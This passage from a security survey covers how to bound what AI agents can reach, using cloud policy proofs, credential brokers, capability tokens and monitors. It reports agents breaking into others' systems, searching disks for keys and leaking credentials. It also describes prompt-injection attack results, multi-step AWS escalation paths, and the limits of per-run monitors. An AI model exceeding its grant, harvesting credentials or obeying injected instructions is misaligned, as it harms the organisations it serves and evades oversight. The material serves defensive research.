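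Predicting what an agent will do is a separate problem. *SoK* argues that predicting whether an agent will take a particular sensitive action, for any possible input, is equivalent to the halting problem, which is deciding whether a program ever stops. This is too strong for an agent with limits on its memory and number of steps, since one could in principle, though not in practice, run it on every possible input. *SoK* also points out that an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on the text it reads.

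This unpredictability doesn't affect an arrangement-only bound, which already treats every program as hostile, but it makes a tighter bound that relies on the agent's good behaviour hard to justify. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, reports in *Posts in Secure IT Practices* that after OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed its own testing records and disclosed that its models had broken into three other organizations' systems.

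### Small trusted programs around the agent

An analyst can still get a tighter bound by relying on the ordinary programs around the agent. Miller and Shapiro describe simple programs that limited the rights of "arbitrarily complex, untrusted programs". Suppose a short program holds the database password and reports only how many orders customers placed this month. If that program is the agent's only route to the database, the agent can learn the number of orders but can't read or change any customer's record. Someone can check this by reading the program.

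The *AuthorityLens* tests show that the surrounding software can greatly affect what an agent can do. They cover 599 possible outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file. Google's Gemini CLI could bring about 552 of them in its ordinary modes but only 76 in its planning mode, which removes the shell. Another agent, OpenCode, could bring about the same 537 outcomes in its planning and normal modes, because its planning mode restricts file editing but keeps the shell. Removing one tool makes no difference if another can do the same thing. Chen, Jing and colleagues note that they may have missed some routes, so the true counts could be higher.

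An analyst testing whether a right can leak has to keep trusted programs in the graph. Li and Tripunitara explain that others can still use a trusted subject as an intermediary even if it never starts a transfer itself, so Harrison and colleagues were mistaken to suggest deleting such subjects from the matrix before the test. In the example, if the agent can read the short program's settings file, it can take the database password without the program doing anything. The analyst therefore has to check that no chain of take rights leads from the agent to the place where the program keeps its password.

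## AWS policy analysis: proving what a cloud role allows

An analyst searching a graph for chains of take rights needs to know what each credential permits. In AWS, this can be hard to work out even for a single role, because several documents written by different people may affect what it permits. AWS has built software that proves what a set of access rules allows, and other researchers have applied similar methods to chains of roles.

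### Why no single document gives the answer

An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny actions on resources, sometimes only under conditions such as a request coming from the company's own network. AWS refuses every request by default. It grants one only if an allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. The statements may be in several kinds of policy:

| Kind of policy | What it applies to | What it does |
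|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | A user or role | Allows or denies actions by that user or role |
| Resource policy | A bucket, queue or other resource | Allows or denies actions on the resource by particular users, roles or accounts |
| Permissions boundary | A user or role | Limits what the identity policies can allow |
| Organization policy | Whole accounts | Limits what anyone in those accounts can do, or what anyone can do to their resources |
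| Trust policy | A role | Determines who may use the role |

A role's effective permissions are the requests that AWS would grant after combining all of these. Let $I$, $R$, $B$ and $O$ mean that the identity policies, resource policy, boundary and organization policies allow a request, and let $D$ mean that any of them explicitly denies it. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, give a formula that simplifies to:

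$$\text{same account: } O \wedge (R \vee (I \wedge B)) \wedge \neg D$$

$$\text{different accounts: } O \wedge R \wedge I \wedge B \wedge \neg D$$

When a role and a bucket are in the same account, either the role's policy or the bucket's policy can grant access to the bucket. Someone who reads only the policy on an agent's role will miss any access that the bucket's policy grants to that role. When the role and the bucket are in different accounts, both policies have to allow the request.

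The boundary also doesn't limit every grant of access. If a resource policy grants access directly to the user or role session making the request, AWS allows the request even if the boundary doesn't mention that action, unless a policy explicitly denies it. Some resources have stricter rules. For example, according to AWS, an encryption key's own policy must allow access.

A small mistake in one policy can change what a role is allowed to do. In a financial institution's AWS configuration, Shevrin and Margalit found a policy that someone had apparently copied from another account without changing all the account numbers. One of its statements still denied certain actions to a role in the original account. It didn't affect the role with the same name in the new account, so that role could do what the policy was presumably meant to prevent.

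### Turning a policy into a formula

Simple checking tools look for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that lets everyone in. They can miss problems because they don't work out how the statements interact, and there are far too many possible requests to try them all. In 2018, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described a tool called Zelkova that considers every possible request at once. It translates a policy into a logical formula and gives it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a formula true. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. The theories are rules for reasoning about things like text and numbers.)

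Suppose a company has an agent that summarizes the files in a bucket called `reports`. The policy on its role has two statements, and no other policy affects the bucket:

- Allow reading `reports/*`.
- Deny reading `reports/payroll/*`.

With $a$ for the action and $r$ for the file's full name, the policy becomes

$$A = (a = \text{read} \wedge r \text{ starts with reports/}) \wedge \neg (a = \text{read} \wedge r \text{ starts with reports/payroll/})$$

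For `reports/sales/may.csv`, the first bracket is true and the second is false, so $A$ is true and the agent can read the file. For `reports/payroll/may.csv`, both brackets are true, so $A$ is false.

The company also has a rule that no agent may read payroll files. An administrator can write this limit as another policy, $B$, which allows everything else:

$$B = \neg (a = \text{read} \wedge r \text{ starts with reports/payroll/})$$

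The agent's policy follows the rule if $A$ is no broader than $B$, meaning that every request allowed by $A$ is also allowed by $B$. This is the same as saying that no request satisfies

$$A \wedge \neg B$$

Here $\neg B$ is true only for requests to read a payroll file, and $A$ excludes all such requests, so the formula has no solution. The result holds for every possible file name, including names of files nobody has created yet.

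Suppose a colleague changes the second statement so that it denies only requests from outside the company's network. The solver finds a solution, a request from inside the network to read `reports/payroll/may.csv`. If the agent runs inside that network, it can read the payroll files. A person skimming the policy would still see a statement that denies access to payroll.

Backes and colleagues give a similar example from a university course. A policy lets everyone read the course's files but denies students access to the exam answers. Anyone who isn't a student, including strangers on the internet, can therefore read the answers. In another example, a message queue's policy requires any source named in a request to be an approved one. A request that names no source meets this condition, so anyone can send messages to the queue.

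Wildcards make the problem harder than these formulas suggest. The pattern `ab*bc` should not match `abc`, even though `abc` begins with `ab` and ends with `bc`. With wildcards, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Still, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer. If they run out of time, or if the policy contains something Zelkova can't translate, it returns "unknown", which a cautious analyst should treat as "allowed".

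### From yes-or-no answers to a list of who has access

Zelkova users had to know which question to ask and write it as a policy. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020) replaced the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?" An administrator reads a short list of findings and decides whether each is intended.

Listing every allowed request would be impossible, since there are $2^{128}$ internet addresses of the newer kind alone. The method instead groups requests by the values that appear in the policy. In the paper's example, a policy allows requests from networks A and B, and from organization 2. It then denies requests from network B unless they come from organization 1. This gives nine groups:

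| | Organization 1 | Organization 2 | Any other organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Network B | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Any other network | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

Five of the groups have access, but three findings are enough to describe them. The algorithm starts with the broadest description and narrows it only where necessary:

1. It checks whether a request from an unlisted network and an unlisted organization gets in. None does, so "everyone" is too broad.
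2. It checks each listed network and organization separately. Network A has access even with an unlisted organization, and organization 2 has access even from an unlisted network, so both become findings.
3. Network B and organization 1 fail that test, so the algorithm checks them together. This combination has access and becomes the third finding.

The findings cover every request that the policy allows, so an administrator who approves all of them has approved the whole policy. They may also cover a few requests that AWS would deny, such as those from organization 2 through network B. Excluding these would require findings with exceptions, which are harder to read.

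The team began with 1,387 policies in real use and kept the 165 that had at least ten possible findings. For 64% of these, the algorithm returned no more than a fifth of the possible findings. It took less than half a second per finding for every policy but one. The team didn't test whether administrators made better decisions with the findings.

AWS launched the method in December 2019 as part of IAM (Identity and Access Management) Access Analyzer. By 2022, Zelkova was generating about a billion solver queries a day, up from a thousand a day five years earlier. Upgrading a solver at that scale was risky because a new version could be faster on most queries but time out on some that the old version had answered. When AWS uses the answer to block public access, it treats a timeout as "public", so an upgrade could lock people out of a bucket whose policy nobody had changed. AWS therefore added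 the new solver, cvc5, alongside the older ones. According to the University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, cvc5 now handles about a billion calls a day across Amazon's products.

### Combining a role's policies

Zelkova analysed policies one at a time, and you can't simply combine its separate answers to get a role's effective permissions. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using the example of a role called Ace, in account 111, that tries to read a file from a bucket in account 222. Ace's policy allows this, and the bucket's policy allows account 111 but doesn't mention Ace.

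AWS grants the request because the bucket's owner has trusted account 111, and that account has passed the access on to Ace. But if Zelkova checks the bucket's policy with Ace as the requester, it finds no match. An analyst who required both policies to allow Ace would wrongly conclude that Ace had no access. The team's analyser therefore checks the bucket's policy twice, once for Ace and once for Ace's account:

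$$I_{\text{Ace}} \wedge (R_{\text{Ace}} \vee R_{111})$$

The team compared this analyser with the software that AWS uses to grant or refuse requests. The two agreed on all of about 1,500 tests covering combinations of policy types and outcomes. The tests also revealed two unusual cases that AWS's documentation hadn't described properly, and AWS has since corrected the documentation. The tests relied on Zelkova to interpret each policy correctly, so they are evidence only about how the policies combine.

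Amazon uses the analyser internally to list every user and role that can access its stores of sensitive customer data. The analyser answers 99% of requests within 349 milliseconds.

AWS has also applied formal methods to the software that enforces the rules. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* describes a replacement for that software, which AWS deployed in 2024 after formally verifying that it behaved like the previous version. The replacement handles a billion requests a second.

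### What AWS customers can check in 2026

IAM Access Analyzer now offers several kinds of analysis, which AWS describes in its user guide:

| Analysis | What it finds | Limitation when assessing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| External access | Resources that someone outside the account or organization can use | It treats the company's own agents as trusted |
| Internal access | Users and roles that can use a selected resource | Someone has to select the resources |
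| Unused access | Roles, keys, passwords and permissions that nobody has used recently | An agent may need a permission only occasionally |
| Custom checks | Whether a policy allows something it shouldn't, such as access the previous version didn't allow | It covers only the policies that someone submits |

Unit 42 found a broad default role in AWS's agent service. The external analysis would not have flagged that role's access to the customer's own resources, because the agent and those resources were in the same account, which the analysis treats as a zone of trust.

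The internal analysis, introduced in June 2025 (AWS, 2025), is more useful for agents. *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes how it combines identity policies, resource policies, organization policies and boundaries. But it starts from a resource and lists the roles that can use it, whereas an analyst classifying an agent needs to start from the role. To get the agent's full list of permissions this way, the company would have to monitor every resource, and AWS charges for each one. The analysis also covers only some services, which AWS (2025) lists as S3 storage and the databases DynamoDB and RDS, and it doesn't work for organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

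The unused-access analysis might have helped Capital One, whose firewall role did not ordinarily list storage buckets. AWS can also generate a new policy from a role's past activity. That activity may be a poor basis for an agent's policy, because the agent's next task may need different permissions. If the agent has already used a permission it shouldn't have had, the new policy may also include it.

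The check for new access uses the formula $A \wedge \neg B$, with the new version of the policy as $A$ and the old one as $B$. Customers can run it before a change takes effect, so a company could require a person to approve any change proposed by a coding agent that would give a role more access. The external analysis runs after a change, usually within 30 minutes but sometimes not until the next daily scan, so it can miss access that lasts only briefly.

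### Azure and the Cedar language

*Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that research covers AWS's tools well but has given little dedicated attention to Microsoft's Azure. *CloudSec* (2023) presents an open-source framework in which users can define their own types of policy and check them with a solver. It also describes Quacky, an open-source tool for AWS and Azure that measures how permissive a policy is by counting the requests it allows. This count can mislead, because a policy that allows reading a thousand public images scores as more permissive than one that allows deleting a single customer database.

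AWS also created Cedar, an open-source language that companies can use to write access rules for their own applications. *Cedar* (2024) explains that the language's design balances the range of rules people can write against safety, speed and ease of analysis. Customers can use Cedar to analyse their own policies much as AWS uses Zelkova. If a company wrote the rules for its agent's tools in Cedar, it could check in advance what those tools would allow, as long as every request went through the software that enforces the rules.

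### When a role can obtain a stronger one

These analyses cover what a role can do at present, but some roles can gain further access. Suppose the reporting agent's role also lets it create and run jobs, which are short programs that AWS runs on request, and attach any role in the account to a job it creates. The account has a backup role that can read every file, including payroll. The agent can then read the payroll files in two steps:

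1. It creates a job and attaches the backup role.
2. It runs the job, which reads the payroll files and returns their contents.

The proof about the agent's own role is still correct, because AWS would refuse a payroll request made under that role. In the take-grant model, permission to attach the backup role is a take right to it. More payroll denials on the agent's role wouldn't help, so the company would have to limit which roles the agent can attach to a job.

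*Leveraging AI Planning For Detecting Cloud Security Vulnerabilities* (2024) identifies this as a key limitation of tools like Zelkova, which analyse only the current state of an organization. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) makes a similar argument. It says that an attacker doesn't care whether a policy is too permissive, only whether a compromised identity can reach something sensitive. (SpecterOps sells software that looks for such paths.)

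A graph tool can find many of these paths. It draws an arrow from one role to another if the first can use or change the second, then follows the arrows, as in forward chaining. But forward chaining assumes that gaining new access never removes existing access. In AWS, a role may gain a policy that allows one action and denies another, so the order of the steps can matter.

Shevrin and Margalit deal with this by using model checking, which explores the states a system can pass through. Let $s_0$ be the starting arrangement of roles and policies. Let $T(s, s')$ mean that one permitted action turns arrangement $s$ into $s'$, and let $G(s)$ mean that the attacker has reached the target. For paths of $k$ steps, the program looks for a solution to

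$$T(s_0, s_1) \wedge T(s_1, s_2) \wedge \dots \wedge T(s_{k-1}, s_k) \wedge G(s_k)$$

It starts with short paths and increases $k$. Any solution gives the sequence of actions that leads to the target.

In the main example, an administrator can manage every role in one department except the administrator's own. A bucket of classified files is open only to another department. The administrator can't read the files directly but can get to them in five steps: create a new role, give it broad permissions, switch to it, use it to remove the bucket's policy, and read the files. A tool that looked for dangerous patterns might not flag either the administrator's policy or the bucket's.

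The model assumes that attackers know every resource in the organization, that stolen credentials don't expire, and that network restrictions don't block them. These assumptions are cautious, so some of the paths it finds may not work in practice. It can also miss real paths, because it includes only the AWS actions and methods of gaining access that the researchers have encoded.

### Results from one financial institution

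Shevrin and Margalit tested the program's speed by adding paths to real configuration data from a large financial institution. In single accounts with 200 to 700 resources, it found paths of one to five steps in under 40 seconds on a laptop. This speed required converting all text into yes-or-no variables. A version that analyzed text directly often failed to find the longer paths within 20 minutes.

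Searches across several accounts took longer. The program found a two-step path in 26 seconds with 5 accounts, 63 seconds with 10 and 389 seconds with 80. Only the five-account search finished in under a minute, although the paper's abstract gives that time for tens of accounts.

The institution's security team then used the program on a pre-production system of about 100 accounts. They asked 141 questions, such as who could read files in a particular bucket, and the program found at least one path for 99 of them. About 60% of the paths had only one step, and the institution had intended some of these. Only two paths had five steps. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing. Changing a single policy was usually enough to close most of the paths to a target.

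This is some of the better evidence on how often chains occur, because the team examined the system without waiting for a break-in. Most of the paths were short. Shevrin and Margalit note that Verizon's 2020 data breach report also found that most real attacks take few steps. However, the data come from one institution, and the team chose which targets to ask about.

For the other 42 questions, Shevrin and Margalit found no path within ten steps. They couldn't rule out longer paths because they left out the part of the algorithm that can do so. Ruling them out is possible in principle, since their model allows only a fixed number of new resources and so avoids the undecidability of the general safety problem.

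### What a correct proof leaves out

Suppose the reporting agent can no longer create jobs, and the solver has proved that its role can't read the payroll folder. The agent can also save and replace summaries in `reports/summary/`. Each of the following changes leaves the agent's AWS policies, and therefore the proof, exactly as they were:

| Change | What the agent can do as a result |
|---|---|
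| Someone saves the payroll system's password in `reports/archive/` | Log in to the payroll system |
| A nightly job starts copying salaries into `reports/finance/` | Read the salaries |
| The agent gets permission to edit release code on GitHub, which runs with a powerful AWS role | Use the powerful role by changing the code |
| A report contains text telling the agent to falsify old summaries | Nothing new, but it may now use its existing permissions to do harm |

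The password creates a stored-secret link. The solver's formula represents a file only by its name, so the analysis can't distinguish a file of sales figures from one that contains a password. The company would have to scan the files' contents to find such passwords.

The salaries reach the agent the same way Alice's copies reach Bob. The policies show that the nightly job can read one folder and write to the other, but only the job's code shows that it copies salaries. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026), which is about connected devices, reports finding no earlier work that verified how information flows under such policies. An analyst could detect the salaries' path by assuming that a job may copy anything it can read to anywhere it can write, but this would raise many false alarms.

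In the GitHub example, AWS's policies show that the release program can use the powerful role, and GitHub's settings show that the agent can edit the program. Each company could describe its own permissions correctly without revealing the whole path from the agent to the role. Access Analyzer has the same limitation when a customer shares a bucket with another AWS account. AWS says the service has no information about the users and roles in that account, partly to protect the account owner's privacy.

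The last change doesn't give the agent any new access. The agent needs permission to replace summaries so that it can correct mistakes, and the same permission lets it falsify the summaries. The proof depends only on how access is arranged, so it can't show whether the agent will correct summaries or falsify them. But if the company denies the agent's role permission to change last year's summaries, the solver can prove that AWS will refuse any attempt to change them under that role, whatever text the agent reads.

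## Credential brokers: keeping an agent's reach equal to its grant

The AWS solver can prove that a role can't read the payroll folder, but the proof doesn't cover a password that someone leaves in a file the role can read. Capability security avoids this problem by running the agent in an environment that contains no such passwords. A credential broker holds the keys and performs approved operations, so the agent can request an operation without seeing a key.

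### Taking away the stray credentials

In the laptop example, a coding agent with permission to edit one project could delete customer records after three hops. Suppose the company moves the agent into a sandbox that holds only a copy of the project and a program that runs its tests. The sandbox has no cloud role, doesn't run under the developer's account, and can connect only to a broker. The agent's only credential is a session handle, a string that the broker uses to match each request to its session and that no other service accepts.

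In the earlier notation, $C_0 = \{\text{handle}\}$. The environment file with the storage key isn't in the sandbox, so the first round adds nothing and $C^* = \{\text{handle}\}$. The reachable closure consists of editing the project, running its tests, and any operations the broker will perform for that session. If somebody chose those operations deliberately, the closure equals the grant.

This result holds however the model behaves. An agent that searches the disk for another key, as the PocketOS agent did, finds none. The company can determine what this agent can reach by checking only the sandbox and the broker's list of operations, without tracing every forgotten token in its systems.

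A small gap remains because the project's own files may contain a key, or an approved operation may return one. For example, a request to create a test database might return the database's password. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) treats admitting any new resource that a call returns as a separate decision from allowing the call. A broker could keep the password and give the agent a handle to the database instead.

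### One request through a broker

Suppose the agent has to add a web domain to the company's staging website. As at Railway, the hosting company offers no token limited to managing domains. The request goes through these steps:

1. The agent calls the broker's `add_domain` tool with its session handle, the name of the website and the new domain.
2. The broker looks up the session's grant and checks that it includes this operation.
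3. The broker checks the resource. The grant covers the staging website, so a request to change the live one fails here.
4. The broker checks that the grant hasn't expired and that nobody has withdrawn it.
5. The broker takes the hosting key from its store, writes the request to the hosting company and sends it.
6. The broker logs the request, removes any credentials from the reply and returns the result to the agent.

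The hosting key could delete the production database, but a request to do that would fail at step 2. The broker therefore limits which operations the agent can perform, even though the hosting company's tokens don't.

In step 5, the broker has to write the request itself. If it only attached the key to a request the agent had written, the agent could do anything the key permits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes SUDP, a design that applies the same principle to approvals. The user approves a standardized description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only the matching operation.

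The timing of step 4 matters too. Zhou and Zhang point out that someone may withdraw approval for a message while it waits in a queue. A broker that checks only when the request arrives would still send the message, so the broker should check again just before acting.

### Macaroons: tokens that holders can only narrow

An agent may need to give another agent part of its access without asking the broker for a new grant. This requires a token whose access any holder can narrow but none can widen. Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, have this property.

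A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of conditions and a signature. The service that issues it makes the first signature with a secret key $K$ and a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the code, and the code doesn't reveal the key. To add a condition, a holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

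$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{identifier}), \quad s_1 = \text{HMAC}(s_0, c_1), \quad s_2 = \text{HMAC}(s_1, c_2)$$

Suppose a file service gives a main agent a macaroon for the `reports` folder. The main agent narrows it for a research agent, which narrows it again for a charting agent:

| Holder | Conditions | Signature | What the token permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | None | $s_0$ | Reading and changing everything in `reports` |
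| Research agent | $c_1$: reading only | $s_1$ | Reading everything in `reports` |
| Charting agent | $c_1$, and $c_2$: only `may.csv`, until 3 p.m. | $s_2$ | Reading one file until 3 p.m. |

The charting agent sends the service the identifier, both conditions and $s_2$. The service recomputes $s_2$ from $K$, then checks that the request meets both conditions. If the charting agent removed $c_2$, it would have to send $s_1$ instead, which it can't compute from $s_2$. Neither agent had to contact the service to narrow the token.

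A macaroon is still a bearer token, so a thief who copies it can use it within its conditions. The service must also be able to enforce each condition. Crane could have added a "domains only" condition to a macaroon for PocketOS only if Railway's software could enforce it.

Someone also has to choose the right conditions. According to Zhou and Zhang, a system called CAPMAS selects a scope by matching its meaning to the task, then passes it on using macaroons. The macaroons' signatures prevent later agents from widening the scope, but they don't show that the original choice was right.

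### Brokers for existing services

Most services accept OAuth tokens or API keys and do not support macaroons. MiniScope, a research system, works with OAuth. According to Zhou and Zhang, it selects permissions to cover the agent's proposed plan and makes the requests during that session, so the agent never sees a reusable credential.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that MiniScope asks the user to approve the set, which it chooses with an integer program. In its simplest form, such a program gives each scope $s$ a cost $w_s$ and sets $x_s$ to 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. It then looks for

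$$\min \sum_s w_s x_s \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{s \in S_m} x_s \ge 1 \text{ for every planned call } m$$

where $S_m$ is the set of scopes that would each authorize call $m$. Google publishes such sets for every method of 517 programming interfaces and leaves the choice among them to the developer.

A task may have no single smallest grant. One plan might need a local secret while another sends data to an outside service, and neither permission includes the other. MiniScope uses a cost model to choose in such cases, but *Incomparable Minima* notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Whoever sets the costs therefore decides which risk the user should prefer.

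Remote MCP servers such as Railway's, which give an agent short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, can act as brokers for a single service. OAuth allows such a token to specify the service it is for, so other services will reject it. However, Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes in MCP's authorization standard as coarse. Zhu and Cai (2026) conclude in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that the protocol makes tools easier to connect but does not establish trustworthy delegation.

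*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAUTH, a system that authorizes only the specific operations a task requires, such as a transfer of one amount to one recipient. PAUTH allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call in tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks and attacks, and on a deployment of the OpenClaw agent.

A broker can also supply the key for the AI model itself. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, runs an optional service called Console that stores a team's OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key and uses it to call the model, so team members never see the key. A similar arrangement could have protected the key that METR's agent revealed to a stranger, although the stranger could still have used the model through the agent.

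### A ceiling the agent can't raise

A grant that suits the start of a task may be too narrow later. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that finishes testing and has to push its work to a shared repository. The agent now needs permission to alter a remote branch, even though its model and tools have not changed. Granting everything at the start would give the agent too much authority for most of the task, but asking the user before every action would tire them.

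Their solution is a fixed ceiling $B$, the set of all effects that the user is willing to allow under the grant. The authority in force at time $t$, written $P_t$, can move below it. A monitor outside the agent's control receives a proposed set of permissions and removes anything above the ceiling:

$$P_t = P_t^{\text{proposed}} \cap B$$

The agent's authority may shrink at any time. It may grow only if evidence meets the grant's conditions, and only a new grant from the user can raise $B$. The grant also lists the changes the agent may undergo, such as revising its plan. Any other change, such as switching model providers, suspends the grant.

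Zhang and Zhang prove a non-amplification theorem, which states that no sequence of permitted changes can take the agent's effects beyond what the user granted. For an action $a$, let $\text{Req}(a)$ be the effects that the monitor has checked and $\text{Eff}(a)$ the effects that actually occur. Then

$$\text{Eff}(a) \subseteq \text{Req}(a) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B$$

The proof is short because the assumptions do most of the work:

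- Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
- No action does more than the monitor has checked.
- The authority in force, including any that the agent passes on, stays within a ceiling set by a user.
- The agent can't alter the monitor.

A stray credential breaks the first assumption, because the agent can use it without going through the monitor. Zhang and Zhang show how the second can fail when an agent's software loads a new network tool without updating the monitor. The agent then asks to run a local test, which the grant allows, but the test now sends its output to an outside server. The monitor applies its rules correctly to an outdated picture of the system, and the agent can repeat the leak any number of times.

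The *escalation closure* is all the authority an agent could come to hold, up to the ceiling. It starts with the agent's initial authority and grows whenever the agent's behavior with the authority collected so far could produce the evidence for more, until nothing new qualifies.

Suppose an agent may merge code after 20 passing test runs and release it to customers after 10 successful merges. If the agent writes its own tests, it can produce all this evidence itself, so its escalation closure includes releasing code from the first day. If a release also needs a person's signature, the closure includes merging but not releasing until someone signs.

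This is a serious objection to schemes in which agents earn autonomy through good performance. Such a scheme may reduce accidents, but against a deceptive or hijacked agent it guarantees only the limits that apply at the highest stage the agent can reach through its own conduct. Letting unused permissions lapse doesn't help, since the agent can earn them again.

Zhang and Zhang report no measurements and don't say how to choose the ceiling $B$, which offers little protection if it is too high and interrupts useful work if it is too low.

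### Limits that hold along a chain of agents

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proves a related result for agents that delegate to other agents. At each handover, software outside the model gives the new agent only those resources and actions that both its parent's scope and its own role allow. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and every agent inherits the damage budget that earlier agents have already used up. The resources that agent $i$ can affect are

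$$BR_i = R_i \cap \{\, r : \text{score}(r) \le \beta_i - \text{used}_i \,\}$$

where $R_i$ is its permitted resources and $\beta_i$ its budget. Suppose the budget is 0.8 and the main agent has used 0.3. A sub-agent has at most 0.5 left, so it can't touch a database with a score of 0.6, even if its role includes that database.

Permitted resources and budgets cannot grow along the chain, and the amount used cannot fall. So $BR_i \subseteq BR_{i-1}$, and an intruder who takes over a sub-agent can affect no more than that sub-agent's position allows. The theorem doesn't require the set to shrink, so if every role is as broad as the first, the last agent may be able to affect almost as much as the first.

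Narrowing also can't correct a request that was wrong to begin with. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that each agent in a long chain may act as an "unthinking router" and pass on a subtle misunderstanding.

### When the broker is the confused deputy

Much like Hardy's compiler, a broker has far more authority than the programs whose requests it carries out. Suppose two teams' agents share a broker that has one hosting key for both teams' websites. If an agent from the first team asks the broker to change the second team's website, and the broker checks only that the operation is on its list of allowed operations and that its own key works, it will make the change.

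The broker has to check each request against the caller's grant, regardless of what the broker's own key allows. It can also stop accepting website names and instead give each session a handle for each website in its grant. An agent without a handle for the other team's website then has no way to request a change to it. The shell does the same thing when it opens files for `cat`.

Neither measure helps if someone deceives the agent into requesting an action that its grant allows. Muruaga tested this with InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 attacks that plant instructions in the data an agent reads. The system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of the 510 attempts to cause direct harm succeeded. Those attacks needed only one action, which was within the agent's scope.

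A broker could block some of them by checking details, such as whether a payment goes to a supplier the company already uses. It can't do this for every task, because the right recipient may appear only in the email the agent is reading.

### The OpenCode Console breach

A broker also collects many keys in one place. On the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder got into an old OpenCode system. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, quotes an email in which the company told users that it had been decommissioning the system and that provider keys saved in Console "may have been exposed". The company said 1.4% of Console users were affected.

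The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) explains why Console's own controls couldn't limit the damage. A budget set in Console applies only to requests that pass through Console, so someone with a copy of the key can avoid it by calling OpenAI directly. Deleting the key from Console doesn't stop them either, because only the provider can revoke it.

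Several users reported charges they hadn't made, including one who put the loss at $1,700. As of 19 October, OpenCode had not confirmed that anyone had copied or used a key. It said the breach was related to a "distillation attack", in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model, but didn't explain how. InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці. Хакери зламали консоль OpenCode та «накрутили» користувачам рахунки* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic and Google blocked keys they believed were exposed, and that OpenAI was refunding its customers.

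Keys that users had kept on their own machines were not affected, because OpenCode never received them. This does not show that keys are safer on laptops. In an invented example, 200 developers each keep a key on a laptop and each has a 2% chance of having it stolen in a year, so thieves take four keys in an average year. If a broker holds all 200 keys instead and has a 1% chance of a break-in that year, the average falls to two, but a single break-in exposes all 200.

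A company can reduce that worst case by giving the broker weaker keys. Poireault reports that the security firm Safeguard advises adding a dedicated, restricted key to Console instead of reusing a production key, and setting spending limits with the provider. These limits still apply if someone steals the key. A broker that stores only short-lived tokens would also lose less in a theft, although it needs some lasting credential to renew them.

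Other companies that hold customers' keys face the same risk. OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026) describes an August breach at a Taiwanese hosting platform that exposed users' environment variables, including their keys for AI services.

### Allowed actions that combine into a forbidden result

A broker that checks each request separately may approve every step of a theft. If an agent is allowed to read confidential documents and send email outside the company, it can email a confidential document to an outsider without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's system keeps a record of the session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair, such as reading confidential data and sending a message outside the company.

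Muruaga tested the system without relying on the model to resist the attack, by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The defence reduced the success rate of attempts to send data out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of attack, to zero. But protection depends on a complete list of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded. An agent can also avoid the check by reading data in one session and sending it in another, because each session has its own record.

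*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case that no one can detect from the record of a single session. A user lets an assistant share when they are free, but not why they are busy. In each of two weeks, the user is free on Tuesday afternoon and on Thursday. In the first week, the user has an ordinary meeting on Tuesday morning, and the assistant offers Tuesday afternoon. In the second week, the user has a confidential job interview that morning, and the assistant offers only Thursday.

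Each offer is acceptable, since the user really was free at that time. But the assistant's choice depended on something it had no permission to share, and someone who knew its habits might guess the reason. The rule it broke concerns pairs of runs, $t$ and $t'$:

$$\text{request}(t) = \text{request}(t') \;\wedge\; \text{free}(t) = \text{free}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{offer}(t) = \text{offer}(t')$$

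A single run can't break this rule, because it always matches itself. If a monitor looks at one run alone and flags it, that is a false alarm. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a monitor that checks runs one at a time and never raises false alarms can't detect any violation of this rule, however capable it is. None of the six guardrails they surveyed compares runs.

They also asked nine language models to judge the actions in such a pair. The models approved nearly every action when they saw it alone, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. A separate test covered a failure that is visible within a single run, and the agent exceeded what the user had consented to in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that considered the actions together prevented all the failures.

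The theorem is about monitors that watch an agent after it has seen the private information, but a broker can act before then. If the broker's calendar operation returns only free and busy times, the assistant never learns about the interview, so its offer can't depend on it. This works when someone knows beforehand which details the task doesn't need. An assistant that must also decide which meetings to move may need to know what they are for.

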